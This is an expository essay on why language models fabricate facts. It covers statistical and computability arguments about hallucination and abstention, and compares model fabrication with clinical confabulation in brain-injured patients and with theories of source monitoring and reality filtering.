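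A model may also be unable to represent a pattern that is plainly in the text. Trigram models, which were common in the 1980s and 1990s, predict each word from only the two before it. They can't tell whether "She lost it and was completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind", because the last two words are "out of" whether the prompt begins with "She" or "He". If half the prompts begin with "She" and half with "He", any trigram model gets at least half of them wrong.

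### Tests of the singleton bound

Outsiders can seldom test the bound on commercial models, because developers rarely release the training data. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) therefore uses small models built with training data the researchers controlled. "Monofact" is another name for a singleton fact.

The researchers started with bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it. Each training example was a film fact with six parts: actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. They varied how often the facts repeated, then had each model generate 10,000 facts. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated facts that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%.

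This is half the slope we would expect if the rate of false facts equaled the singleton rate. It is still compatible with the bound, because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose with the singleton rate. The exact numbers varied a lot between types of model and data, so Miao and Kearns tested only the direction of the relationship.

They then trained four small language models, two versions of T5 and two of GPT-2, on invented biographies. Data with fewer singletons again led to fewer false statements. The researchers also deliberately miscalibrated some models by repeating a small part of the training data. In the smallest T5 model, with a singleton rate of about 28%, repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut false statements by roughly 40%. The theory predicts this because a model that is overconfident about facts it was trained on assigns less probability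 to ones it wasn't.

With the repetition, however, the model's accuracy at recalling facts when asked levelled off, while without it accuracy kept improving. In the GPT-2 models, repetition early in training reduced false statements by 8 to 10%, but repetition late in training increased them. These experiments support the mechanism, but they used models far smaller than current chatbots and didn't test whether the singleton rate predicts how often a chatbot fabricates.

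### Statements that nobody has written before

The 2023 proof also assumes that, given the training text, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, and that there are far more false statements than true ones. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, say that a model innovates if it gives any probability to statements outside its training data. They showed from these assumptions alone that a model that innovates almost certainly hallucinates too, whether or not it is calibrated.

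They reason that if the model spreads its probability over many unseen statements, most of them will be false. If it concentrates its probability on a few, it has no basis for selecting the true ones, so those few will probably be false. If there are a million times as many unseen statements as facts, an innovating model has at most a one in a million chance of avoiding all falsehoods. Bad calibration alone therefore doesn't help it avoid them, and neither does more data, as long as the model still innovates.

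The assumptions suit birthdays, but they are much too pessimistic about most of what people ask models to do. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, point out that under these assumptions any new statement is almost certainly false, which leaves almost no room for discovery. Yet AI models contributed to a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra, while the researchers were working on the paper.

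Uzunoglu and colleagues instead assume that there is a "frontier" of unseen statements that the training data makes plausible but doesn't settle. A model that draws from this frontier produces both falsehoods and discoveries. If each statement has a 50% chance of being true, the model produces on average one falsehood for every discovery. If the chance is 80%, it produces one for every four. The researchers also trained models on materials science and on gene regulation, and the models whose training data contained more singletons made more discoveries.

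But a false statement from the frontier is a fabrication only if the model presents it as fact. Das and Srivastava also note that feedback on a model's outputs may reduce hallucination while innovation continues, since their theorem covers models without such feedback.

### Why an error somewhere may not matter

Other proofs come from the theory of what computers can compute. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) presents several, based partly on 2024 work by Xu and colleagues, and concludes that hallucination is mathematically inevitable.

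One is a diagonal argument, a method that goes back to the mathematician Georg Cantor. We number all possible language models 0, 1, 2 and so on, and number all possible questions the same way. We then define the correct answer to each question as something other than what the model with the same number answers. Every model therefore gets at least one question wrong.

Another proof uses the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given computer program will ever stop running. Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this correctly for every program. Suppose a language model answered yes or no and was wrong about only finitely many programs. Someone could put the right answers for those programs in a table and use the model for the rest, which would solve the halting problem. The model must therefore be wrong about infinitely many programs.

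These proofs show that no model can answer everything correctly, which is a much weaker claim than that every model must fabricate. The diagonal argument defines the truth so that it contradicts the models. It shows that no model would be right in every conceivable world, but not that a model must be wrong about the actual one. The halting-problem proof concerns a real problem, but it allows only the answers yes and no. In both cases, a model that answered "I can't tell" would either count as wrong or fall outside the proof.

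The proofs also don't show how often errors occur. Mohsin and colleagues argue that each model errs on infinitely many inputs. Their proof contains a slip. It chooses the model to contradict by taking the remainder of k divided by k + 1, which is always k, so each model on the list faces only one question designed to defeat it. But Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, prove a similar theorem in a different way, so the conclusion still holds.

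Even infinitely many errors can be rare. If you toss a fair coin until it lands heads, there are infinitely many ways to need more than 20 tosses (21, 22, 23 and so on), but the chance that any of them happens is less than one in a million. Suzuki and colleagues prove that, with enough correct training data, the probability of hallucination can similarly be as small as we like, whatever the truth is and whatever questions users tend to ask.

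Suzuki and colleagues' proof uses a program that memorises the answers to short questions and returns a blank for everything else. For questions of up to 20 characters in a 27-character alphabet, their formula requires more than 10^30 examples. They don't propose building the program. They argue that if models make errors often enough to matter, the cause must be the data or the algorithm, and a diagonal argument can't explain it.

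*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) draws a similar distinction for programs that see examples from an unknown language and must generate new ones. For some collections of languages, no program can keep the number of errors finite, but a program can make the share of errors in its output tend to zero. For other collections, no program succeeds even when a high error rate is allowed.

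The singleton bound is more worrying in practice because it gives a frequency. More data also may not help much. Kalai and Vempala note that the share of items that appear exactly once often stays about the same as the data grows when a few items are very common and many are rare, as with words in a language.

### How abstention escapes the bound

A model that answers every question with "I don't know" makes no errors, which is consistent with Theorem 1. In the example of the stranger's birthday, suppose the source always gives a date. The model gives the true date a probability of zero, so it still misclassifies half the test. But it gives "I don't know" a probability of 1, which is above the threshold, while the source gives it 0, so δ is 1. The minimum error rate is then 2 × 0.5 − 0.005 − 1 = −0.005, which rules nothing out because it is negative.

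Two other models also avoid errors. One only repeats sentences from an error-free training text, but it matches the source badly because it gives no probability to anything new. The other is a perfect copy of the source, but learning it could take an unlimited amount of text.

The bound therefore applies to a model trained on a limited amount of text, insofar as the model still imitates that text's mix of answers and abstentions. Adding more examples of "I don't know" doesn't remove the problem by itself. If the text has "I don't know" as the response to half the questions about obscure people, a model that imitates it will also abstain on about half of such questions and guess on the rest.

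Kalai and Vempala wrote in 2023 that their result does not mean hallucination is inevitable, since post-training can reduce it, though this makes the model less calibrated. In OpenAI's announcement of the later work, Kalai and colleagues argue more directly that hallucination is avoidable because models "can abstain when uncertain". They attribute the errors that remain after post-training largely to how developers score models.

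The *Nature* paper adds that a model after post-training should be poorly calibrated. Because δ measures only how well a model imitates the source, this is not a recommendation of false confidence. A model that abstains whenever it doesn't know a birthday imitates the source badly, because the source seldom abstains, but its stated confidence could still be perfectly calibrated in the ordinary sense.

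The model has to give up only a modest amount of imitation. Suppose it gives the right date for everyone whose birthday is in its training text and abstains for everyone else. If the people it abstains on account for 20% of the birthday statements in the source, its δ is also 20%, which is just enough to cancel the 20% minimum error rate. It would never fabricate a birthday and would still answer 80% of the questions.

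Such a model must be able to tell whose birthdays it has learned. The theorems don't rule this out, but they don't show how a neural network could do it. A network could do it only if something in it distinguishes a remembered date from a merely plausible one.

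## How patients confabulate, and where models differ from them

Some people with brain injuries confabulate. They can't separate true memories from merely plausible ones, and they recall events that never happened, usually seeming to believe what they say. But they don't simply invent an answer whenever they lack one, which matters when comparing confabulation with fabrication in language models.

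### Four kinds of confabulation

In the late nineteenth century, the Russian psychiatrist Sergei Korsakoff noticed that many alcoholic patients with severe memory loss gave detailed accounts of things they had never done. In 1901 the German psychiatrist Karl Bonhoeffer divided such accounts into "momentary" confabulations, which seemed to cover an embarrassing lapse of memory, and "fantastic" ones, which went far beyond what was needed to cover a lapse. Nahum, Bouzerda-Wahlen and colleagues distinguish four kinds in *Forms of confabulation* (2012).

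In one kind of memory test, people hear a list of words several times and then try to recall it. Words they "recall" that weren't on the list are called intrusions. Healthy people make about one in the whole test. Schnider, von Daniken and Gutbrod (1996), in *The mechanisms of spontaneous and provoked confabulations*, describe a 42-year-old woman who made 37 after being hit by a car. Most came from other tests, some taken days before. Yet she knew where she was, soon managed her daily life alone, and never confabulated in conversation.

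Momentary confabulations are false memories that patients put into words, usually when someone asks them a question. Another woman in the same study made up a story to explain why the hospital had to be in a different city. She also described unrealistic plans for the day but never tried to carry them out.

In behaviourally spontaneous confabulation, patients act on their false memories and are confused about the date, the place or their situation. *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* (Schnider, 2013) describes a retired psychiatrist who was in hospital after an artery in her brain burst. She was convinced that she worked there and repeatedly left her therapy sessions to see her patients. A young lawyer with an inflamed brain searched desperately for her files because she thought a court was expecting her. A 58-year-old woman packed her suitcase and told a nurse goodbye, saying that she had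 to feed her little boy, although her children were all adults.

Fantastic confabulations are rare and conflict with common sense. A 34-year-old man whose brain had been starved of oxygen when his heart stopped claimed for weeks to be a spy. He said that a helicopter had landed in his garden the day before and that armed soldiers had tried to kill him because of his mission at the hospital.

These kinds of confabulation are partly independent. Nahum and his co-authors tested 29 patients with severe amnesia and found that the number of intrusions a patient produced was unrelated to the other three kinds. The "spy" gave more false answers to a questionnaire than anyone else but produced only one intrusion. Momentary and behaviourally spontaneous confabulation do overlap, since people who act on false memories generally also talk about them.

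### Causes and damaged areas

The classic cause of confabulation is Korsakoff's syndrome, in which a lack of thiamine (vitamin B1), often linked to heavy drinking, damages structures deep in the brain. Other causes include head injuries, encephalitis, Alzheimer's disease and a ruptured anterior communicating artery, which lies beneath the front of the brain.

Schnider argues that in behaviourally spontaneous confabulation, the location of the damage matters more than its cause. Leaving aside dementia and acute confusion, every reported patient with a clearly limited lesion had damage in the posterior medial orbitofrontal cortex or in regions directly connected to it. This area lies above the eye sockets, towards the back and the midline, and Schnider thinks it performs an early check on whether a memory belongs to the present.

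Dalla Barba and La Corte (2015), in *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness*, count more than 20 brain regions where damage has accompanied confabulation, but argue that the hippocampus must be at least partly intact for confabulation to occur. They cite a review of 79 confabulating patients, none of whom had hippocampal lesions. Schnider replies that some of his patients confabulated despite extensive damage to the hippocampus. The two sides partly differ in what they call confabulation, since Schnider studies people who act on their false memories, while Dalla Barba mostly counts false answers to questions.

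Amnesia alone doesn't produce the severe form, in which patients live in a false present. Only 6 of the 16 amnesic patients in the 1996 study ever acted on a confabulation, and only 10 of the 29 in the 2012 study did. Occasional false answers are much more common. All 19 patients who took Dalla Barba's questionnaire in the 2012 study gave at least one, whereas healthy people normally give none.

Confabulation can be temporary. Schnider and others followed eight patients for several years, and seven eventually stopped confabulating. But *A longitudinal study of confabulation* (Dalla Barba, Brazzarola and colleagues, 2016) found little change in 13 patients with long-standing confabulation. They gave 471 false answers in a first round of questions and 396 about a year later, a difference that was not statistically significant.

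### Questions that nobody could answer

Bonhoeffer's idea that patients make things up to fill gaps in memory is still popular. StatPearls, an online medical reference, presents it as the hypothesis for why patients confabulate and describes patients who answer wrongly instead of saying "I don't know". *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* bases its definition of confabulation in models on the same idea. If the idea were right, patients would closely resemble a model that supplies a birthday for any name.

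We can test this by asking patients about things they can't know. In the 1996 study, Schnider and his colleagues mixed 15 questions about real things, such as "Where is Los Angeles?", with 15 about things that don't exist, such as "Who is Princess Lolita?" and "What is a water-cove?" They counted how many of the questions about nonexistent things each person answered.

| Group | People tested | Mean | Median | Range |
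|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy people | 12 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0–3 |
| Amnesic patients who acted on confabulations | 5 | 3.2 | 1 | 0–8 |
| Other amnesic patients | 10 | 1.1 | 0 | 0–6 |

The differences between the groups were not significant (P = 0.50), but five people are too few to show that there is no difference. Their average is also misleading, because the published figures imply that the five answered 0, 0, 1, 7 and 8 of the fake questions. Two of them therefore filled gaps about half the time, while the other three rarely or never did, even though all five had acted on false memories.

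The 2012 study repeated the test on more patients with a similar list. Twenty of the 25 who took it answered none of the fake questions. All 25 together answered 15 out of 375, or 4%, which is slightly less than the healthy people did in 1996.

Dalla Barba's Confabulation Battery has 165 questions, and "I don't know" counts as the correct answer to 30 of them. Fifteen of the 30 are about personal events that nobody would remember, such as "Do you remember what you did on March 13, 1985?" The other fifteen are about obscure facts, such as what Marilyn Monroe's father did for a living.

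The 13 patients in the 2016 study were severe confabulators, who gave false answers to at least 40% of ordinary questions about events in their own lives. Yet the "I don't know" questions were among those they answered best, along with questions about basic personal facts like their age and address. They sometimes confabulated on the "I don't know" questions, and did so more often than when asked to define words. Nahum and his colleagues, who used an earlier version of the questionnaire, found false answers to "I don't know" questions so rare that they didn't analyse them separately.

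Some patients confabulate even when asked questions that healthy people and other confabulators mostly answer with "I don't know". *Do you remember what you did on March 13, 1985?* (Dalla Barba, 2009) describes LM, a man with Korsakoff's syndrome who consistently answered such questions. According to Medical Xpress (2009), he said he was in the Senart Forest, where his family often went, on the date in the title. He also claimed to remember wearing shorts and a T-shirt on the first day of summer in 1979. *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome* reports two more patients, C and AB, who confabulated unusually often about unknowable personal events.

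Some confabulators have little trouble storing new information. Schnider and his colleagues showed patients a series of 120 pictures and asked which ones they had already seen. An average of about 20 other pictures separated repeat showings of the same picture, so patients couldn't rely on short-term memory alone. Some patients who acted on false memories still scored in the normal range. They had stored the new information, so their false memories must have had some other cause than a failure to store it.

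### Gap-filling and wishful memories

Gap-filling might still explain some momentary confabulations. In the 2012 study, patients who answered more fake questions also gave more false answers to Dalla Barba's questionnaire, with a correlation of 0.69. Nahum and his co-authors regard this as some support for gap-filling. But only 15 patients took both tests, and one of them, the "spy", had the highest score on each. Without him, the correlation recalculated from the individual scores is about 0.30, which could easily be chance in a group of 14.

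Difficulty switching between tasks was a better predictor. In the trail making test, people first connect numbers in order and then alternate between numbers and letters. The extra time a patient needed for the alternating part accounted for 70% of the variation in false answers to the questionnaire. This suggests poor mental control contributes to momentary confabulation, though the extra time didn't reliably separate patients who acted on their false memories from other amnesic patients.

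When patients do fill gaps in memory, they aren't necessarily hiding anything. Arnold Pick, a psychiatrist who wrote about confabulation in the early twentieth century, suggested that the brain might fill these gaps automatically, as it fills in the blind spot in vision. If so, gap-filling would be much closer to perception, as predictive accounts describe it, than to making an excuse.

A related proposal is that confabulations are partly wishful. The psychologist Aikaterini Fotopoulou and her colleagues found that confabulations tend to be more pleasant than the truth, and proposed that motives bias what patients with amnesia recall. For example, a hospital patient who believes he is at work believes he has a job and is healthy. *No Influence of Positive Emotion on Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* (Liverani, Manuel et al., 2016) cites another study that found a similar bias in patients'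 false recall and recognition.

Liverani and her co-authors doubt that this explains patients who act on their false memories, because those patients mostly carry out ordinary habits and obligations. Some of the patients' false beliefs are also horrible. One man in the 2012 study thought he had to arrange a funeral for his wife and daughter, both of whom regularly visited him. Liverani and her co-authors also found that pleasant pictures didn't change the brain signal they associate with checking whether a memory belongs to the present. But they tested 19 healthy people, so this is only indirect evidence about patients.

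A motive could influence which false memory a patient produces without causing him to mistake it for a true one. Fotopoulou's evidence is mainly about the content of false memories, so it is compatible with the view that patients believe them because a check on memory has failed.

### What goes wrong, and where the content comes from

Patients mostly confabulate about their own lives. In the 2012 study, 18 of the 19 patients who took Dalla Barba's questionnaire gave false answers about personal events or their present situation, but only 5 gave false answers about general knowledge. *Distorted Temporal Consciousness and Preserved Knowing Consciousness in Confabulation* (La Corte, George and colleagues, 2011) describes a patient who confabulated about the personal past, present and future, but not at all about impersonal facts.

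Language models show nearly the reverse pattern. They have no episodic memory, meaning memory of personally experienced events, and they often make up answers about general facts that rarely appear in their training text, such as a little-known person's birthday or the title of a dissertation.

Part of this contrast comes from the choice of questions. Researchers ask patients about famous people and events, and a good model would answer most of those questions correctly too. The fairest comparison uses questions about obscure facts, such as the occupation of Marilyn Monroe's father. Models have often fabricated answers to such questions, while most confabulating patients admit they don't know.

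Models can also invent a personal past if a conversation invites it. *Relational Positioning as a Measurable Risk Object* (2026) reports a test in which a user described a real experience and asked the model to respond in kind. A reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, made up experiences on about 40% of such turns. The rate was about zero in an earlier test with conversations that didn't invite this. An instruction was enough to remove the behaviour. This looks more like autobiographical confabulation than an invented book title does, but a model, unlike a patient, has no real past to get wrong, so any past it describes as its own is false.

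Most confabulations draw on the patient's own life. Dalla Barba and his co-authors sorted the false answers of their 13 patients by type. In the first round, 37% were habits reported as particular events, such as having gone to work the day before. Another 19% were real events in the wrong time or place, and 18% were mix-ups with other events or people. In *Confabulation in Alzheimer's disease and amnesia* (2010), habits made up 42% of confabulations in people with Alzheimer's disease and 62% in other amnesic patients.

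Patients and models are alike, at least at a general level, in replacing something particular with something common. Patients asked about a specific event often report what usually happens, and a model asked for a specific date produces a typical one if it lacks the fact. Dalla Barba's group also found that confabulators tended to judge that they had seen items only once when they had seen them four times, so they seem to have trouble telling repeated items from unique ones.

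Another 18% of the patients' false answers were plausible but had no recognisable link to any personal or public event. These are the closest match to an invented reference, but even they may have had a source that the researchers couldn't identify.

Because most confabulations are plausible, listeners often can't detect them. One patient, MG, was waiting for a brain scan when he told the radiologist that he had only come to accompany a friend. He said the friend's neurologist had noticed that MG also had a problem and had sent him for a scan. The friend didn't exist, but the radiologist didn't suspect this. Similarly, a reader may not suspect that a court case cited by a language model is invented.

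### Conviction, action and correction

Patients' behaviour is good evidence that they believe their false memories. Someone who only wanted to avoid embarrassment would have no reason to pack a suitcase. But this evidence applies mainly to behaviourally spontaneous confabulation. The doctors of the woman who said the hospital was in another city could never tell from her behaviour whether she believed her stories.

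A model can state a date without hedging even when its probabilities are spread over many dates. We don't know of a similar spread in the psychiatrist who left to see her patients. Patients' false answers also seem fairly stable. When Dalla Barba's patients confabulated on a question, they did so again a year later 45% of the time, and in 73% of those cases the content was of the same type. DeepSeek-V3, by contrast, gave three different birthdays in three attempts.

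A chatbot that only writes text can't act on a fabrication, though its user might. A model working as an agent can, but its actions are weaker evidence of belief than a patient's. The agent produces both its actions and its statements by predicting tokens, so its actions aren't independent evidence of what it believes.

Correcting patients often fails. Schnider (2003) describes a man in a hospital in Berne who was convinced that he was in Bordeaux. He admitted that the view from the window didn't look like Bordeaux, but added, "I am not crazy, I know that I am in Bordeaux!" Others defend one false claim with another. *Stranger than Fiction* describes Henry, who had been married for 30 years but said it was four months. When someone asked how he could already have four children, he said they were adopted, which was also false. *Confabulations in Cases of Dementia* describes a woman who talked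 about journeys she had never made and had an explanation for the lack of photographs.

Models are less consistent, since they may keep what they learned in pretraining or abandon it because of irrelevant text. According to *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, models that write out their reasoning can also fail to reconsider it when it conflicts with the facts, which resembles Henry's defence of his marriage. Corrections may not last in either patients or models, though for different reasons. An amnesic patient may forget what a nurse told her, while a chatbot usually starts a new conversation with the same weights as before.

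Patients and models differ most sharply on unanswerable questions. Ardoin, Cai and Wunder, in *Where Confabulation Lives*, use "confabulation" for cases in which a model makes up facts about entities it doesn't know. Most confabulating patients don't make up facts when asked about Princess Lolita, who doesn't exist. An account of fabrication based on these patients therefore needs to explain why models have made up answers to such questions when most patients don't. Patients may keep a sense of whether they know anything at all about a topic and lose only the ability to judge the memories that come to mind.

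### A clinical typology applied to a model

*The Character of Confabulation*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), applies clinical categories to a model. The categories come from the psychiatrist Michael Kopelman, who in 1987 distinguished provoked confabulations, which answer a question, from spontaneous ones. The study covers 200 answers that a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, gave to trivia questions with its reasoning switched on or off.

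A program sorted the answers by three measurements:

- how predictable the model's tokens were, as a stand-in for confident delivery
- how much the model elaborated
- how far its stated confidence differed from its actual confidence.

With reasoning on, the model attempted every question. It answered 17% correctly and, in the study's terms, confabulated on 66% (29% "spontaneous" and 37% "provoked"). With reasoning off, it refused 69% of the questions and answered only 3% correctly.

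Accuracy alone would show the switch as a modest improvement and hide the large increase in false answers. The switch also shows that the model's tendency to abstain depended on how it was run. But the model wasn't very good at choosing which questions to refuse. Of the 31% it didn't refuse, it got only about a tenth right, and it must have refused or missed many that it could answer after reasoning.

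The study tested one model with 1.5 billion weights, tiny by current standards, on one set of questions. The automatic labels agreed fairly well with 50 that people assigned (a kappa of 0.71, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but 50 is a small sample for six categories. We can't tell from these results how often larger models fabricate, or whether reasoning has the same effect on them.

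The clinical labels also fit poorly. Every answer in the study responded to a direct question, so none was spontaneous in the ordinary clinical sense. The study describes spontaneous confabulation as internally coherent, but Dalla Barba and his co-authors quote Kopelman as calling it an "incoherent and context-free retrieval of memories and associations". Schnider and his colleagues had also deliberately stopped using elaborateness to identify the spontaneous form, because elaborateness and acting on a false memory don't always occur together.

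The closest clinical parallel may be intrusions, the false words patients produce when recalling a list. In the 1996 study, patients who recalled more words correctly also produced more intrusions, and Schnider and his colleagues suggested that both came from a broader search of a poor memory. The small model likewise gave more right answers and more wrong ones when it reasoned. The 2012 study didn't find this link in patients, so the parallel is tentative too.

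### The objection that models have no beliefs

In *ChatGPT is Bullshit* (2024), the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater reject the comparison. They use "bullshit" in Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced without concern for the truth. A confabulating patient is trying to describe his past, but they argue that ChatGPT isn't trying to describe anything. It produces convincing text by the same process whether the result is true or false, so in their view, calling only the false results confabulations wrongly suggests a malfunction.

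This is a good objection to the idea that models sincerely misremember, but a weaker one to comparing how patients and models function. An engineer can compare a leaking pump with a leaking heart valve without assuming the pump is alive. Similarly, we can ask whether a system treats stored facts differently from plausible inventions, and what makes it decline to answer, without deciding whether it believes or remembers anything.

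*Stranger than Fiction* explains that researchers define everyday confabulation by features of people's claims, such as how well the evidence supports them, but disagree about which features matter. Sui and colleagues mention a 2023 definition for language models, under which a model confabulates if its confidence in an answer doesn't match what researchers can read inside the network about whether the answer is true.

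The functional approach has to accept differences between patients and models as well as similarities, and one large difference is in how patients answer impossible questions. The approach also makes part of the "bullshit" account testable. If a network had a reliable internal signal of whether its statements were true, the processes behind true and false statements would differ somewhat, even if the signal had too little effect on what the model wrote.

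## The case that fabrication is a failure to check where content came from

Healthy people routinely add details to what they hear. In the 1970s the psychologists Marcia Johnson and John Bransford had people listen to short stories, including one about a spy who threw a secret document into a fireplace just in time. Listeners often claimed later to have heard that the spy burned the document, but the story never said so. He might have been hiding it in an unlit fireplace.

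In *Reality Monitoring*, Johnson recalls that such results made her wonder why people don't lose touch with reality altogether, if they invent this much just by understanding a story. Her answer was that the mind checks where its contents came from. On this view, producing plausible content is a normal part of thinking, and confabulation happens when the check fails. The equivalent claim about language models is that they fabricate because their check is weak or missing, not because anything is wrong with prediction itself.

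### Inferring the source of a memory

Johnson and Carol Raye introduced the idea of reality monitoring in 1981. In 1993 Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay included it in a broader theory, the source-monitoring framework. According to the framework, memories don't carry labels saying where they came from, so people infer a memory's origin from its features.

Johnson and Mitchell, in *Source Monitoring*, describe a quick way and a slow way of judging where a memory came from. The quick judgement compares the features that come to mind with what a person expects of memories from each source. If her memory of a conversation includes a face, a voice and a kitchen, she takes the conversation to be real without thinking about it. The slow judgement brings in further memories and reasoning. Someone may vividly remember Frank talking to Paul at a party, then recall that Frank was out of town that week.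 People tend to use the slow judgement when a mistake would have serious consequences.

The quick judgement can fail because memories from different sources overlap in their features. Some dreams are more vivid than some real events. Suppose a woman's memories of real events average 7 out of 10 for vividness and her memories of imagined ones average 4, each with a standard deviation of 1.5. If she counts everything above 5.5 as real, she will accept about 16% of the imagined events and reject about 16% of the real ones.

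She could do worse than this for two reasons. If she lowers her standard to 4, she will accept half of the imagined events. If an illness fades her real memories to an average of 5, then even with a well-placed standard of 4.5 she will accept about 37% of the imagined events and reject about 37% of the real ones. Both a lax standard and faded memories lead her to accept imagined events as real, but telling her to be stricter is a good remedy only for the lax standard. If her memories have faded, a stricter standard would mostly reduce false memories by making her reject more real ones.

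Memories of real events can also make an imagined one seem real. Henkel and Franklin, in *Reality monitoring of physically similar and conceptually related objects*, found that people were more likely to claim they had seen an object they had only imagined if it resembled something they had seen. The more such objects they had seen, the more often they made the mistake. Expectations have a similar effect. Johnson and Mitchell describe another experiment, in which people waited briefly in an office and later remembered seeing books, though there were none, and didn't remember a skull that had been in the room.

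The slow judgement requires time, attention and something to check against. It can't help if the person never stored the details that would have settled the question, perhaps because she was distracted at the time. Reasoning from other false memories can make things worse, as when Henry explained his four children by saying they were adopted.

Knowing that something is familiar is also easier than knowing its source. Tanyas, Liss and Kuhlmann (2024), in *Information accumulation on the item versus source test of source monitoring*, explain that people can recognise an item from rather vague information but need more complete information to attribute it to a source. When people have to answer after a set delay, they can tell old items from new ones at shorter delays than they need to tell seen items from imagined ones.

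According to Johnson and Mitchell, accurate and inaccurate judgements come from the same process. A healthy person who remembers the wrong source and a patient who remembers a meeting that never happened would therefore differ mostly in degree. But the theory leaves open exactly which part of the process breaks down in patients, and there are several competing answers.

### Searching for a memory and verifying it

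The psychologist Morris Moscovitch attributes confabulation to a failure of strategic retrieval, the deliberate search for a memory. *Confabulation: A Bridge Between Neurology and Psychiatry?*, a review in *Psychiatric Times*, illustrates this kind of search with a man trying to remember the name of someone he met at a party. He pictures himself by the punch bowl, then recalls that Mary came over to introduce a friend, and works towards the name from there.

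A search like this turns up wrong candidates, which people need to reject. In the version that Asaf Gilboa, Moscovitch and others developed, they do this in two stages. They first have an intuitive "feeling of rightness" about whether a candidate fits what they were looking for, and then check it more deliberately against other knowledge. If the feeling of rightness is faulty, a wrong memory seems right as soon as it comes to mind, and if the later check is faulty too, the mistake goes uncorrected.

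Patients confabulate about events from before their injury as well as after it. A man who had a stroke two years ago may be as likely to confabulate about his time in the army as about this morning's breakfast. A failure to store new memories could explain only the confabulation about breakfast, so this pattern supports the idea that retrieval is at fault.

The *Psychiatric Times* review also reports an objection. If patients had a general problem with retrieval, they should confabulate as much about general knowledge as about their own lives, but they don't. One possible reply is that remembering what happened on a particular Tuesday usually takes more searching than remembering the capital of France. Patients do sometimes confabulate about impersonal matters, and *Confabulation* (Moscovitch, 1995) lists historical events, fairy tales and geography among the subjects.

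*Confabulations (II)*, a review of the competing models, favours strategic retrieval because its latest version can incorporate the useful parts of the others. This breadth is also a weakness, since a theory with a search, an early feeling and a late check can explain many different results by attributing each to a fault in a different part.

### A disorder of personal time

Gianfranco Dalla Barba thinks that confabulation involves no failed check. In his theory, people have a "knowing consciousness" for impersonal facts and a "temporal consciousness" that lets them experience events as part of their own past, present or future. He holds that the traces events leave in the brain contain no dates and nothing to distinguish episodes from general facts. A memory becomes an episode in someone's life only through temporal consciousness.

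Dalla Barba and La Corte distinguish temporal consciousness from knowing consciousness. A man uses the first when he thinks of a pen as the one he bought last week and will use this afternoon to sign a cheque, and the second when he thinks of it as one pen among many. Temporal consciousness normally deals with unique things and events, which leave relatively unstable memory traces, and knowing consciousness with repeated ones, whose traces are more stable. In confabulating patients, temporal consciousness still works but can reach only the stable traces, so patients remember a habit, like going to work, as something that happened yesterday.

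The theory also explains why patients confabulate about the present and future. One patient, MB, tried to leave his hospital room because he believed a taxi was waiting to take him shopping for clothes. Another, a 67-year-old woman with Korsakoff's syndrome, told a doctor that her disease began with a sore throat. She said that she couldn't go to school and that her mother had called the doctor.

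Dalla Barba and La Corte accuse monitoring theories of the "fallacy of the homunculus". A homunculus is an imaginary little person in the head, who in this case sorts true memories from false ones and passes the true ones on to consciousness. If the theory just assumes that this little person can tell which memories are true, it hasn't explained how anyone does it.

This is a fair complaint about any theory that simply assumes a checker. It is less of a problem for the source-monitoring framework, in which people judge where content came from by features like vividness, without needing to know the truth beforehand. A vending machine can reject a foreign coin by weight alone, but it will accept one that weighs the same as a local coin. The framework predicts similar mistakes when content from one source has features typical of another.

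Dalla Barba and La Corte's own theory has trouble explaining confabulations that aren't habits. MG told a radiologist that he had only come to the hospital with a friend, but he had no known history of doing so. They suggest that when no habit fits, the hippocampus infers the most plausible explanation of the situation. But healthy people also think of plausible explanations, and they usually know they are guessing. The theory doesn't explain why MG experienced his guess as a memory, and a failure to check where it came from is an obvious possible cause.

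### Schnider's picture task

Armin Schnider's theory of reality filtering is narrower. It covers only patients who act on their false memories, and it says that they have lost an early process that marks a memory as not belonging to the present. The main evidence comes from a task with these steps:

1. A person looks at a long series of pictures, some of which appear more than once, and says of each whether it has already appeared. Familiarity is enough to get this right.
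2. After a break, the person does the task again with the same set of pictures, and must now count only repetitions within the new run.
3. The researchers compare how many false positives the person makes in the two runs. A false positive is a claim that a picture has already appeared in the current run when it hasn't.

Suppose one picture shows a teapot. When it first appears in the second run, it looks familiar from the first run, but the right answer is still "no". To answer correctly, the person has to sense whether the memory of the teapot comes from the current run.

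Schnider reports that healthy people find this task easy. They answer about as fast as in the first run and make very few errors, even after a break of only a minute. Amnesic patients who don't confabulate also do about as well in later runs as in the first. But in patients who act on false memories, false positives rise sharply, even with breaks of 30 to 60 minutes between runs. The rise was larger in patients who were more confused about the date, the place and their situation. Patients who recovered did better on the task as they stopped confabulating.

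Schnider and his colleagues then recorded the brain's electrical activity while healthy people did a similar task. In the first run, the responses to new and repeated pictures differed about 400 to 600 milliseconds after the pictures appeared. In the second run, all the pictures produced a negative signal over the front of the head between 200 and 300 milliseconds, except those appearing for the first time in that run. The pictures that didn't produce this signal are the same ones that confabulating patients get wrong. Schnider concludes that the brain determines whether a memory concerns the present before the person recognises what the memory is about.

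Brain scans of healthy people doing repeated runs of a task showed activity in the posterior medial orbitofrontal cortex. The injuries of 14 patients who had been confused about reality for weeks or months overlapped most in the same area.

Schnider links the filter to extinction, in which an animal gives up an expectation that no longer comes true. A monkey that has learned to find food under a certain cup will stop choosing that cup once the food stops appearing. Monkeys with damage to this part of the orbitofrontal cortex have a specific difficulty with extinction, and the area has many neurons that fire when an expected reward fails to arrive. Schnider hypothesizes that the human brain uses the same signal to mark a memory as irrelevant to the present. This would explain why the retired psychiatrist kept leaving her therapy sessions to see patients, although she never found any.

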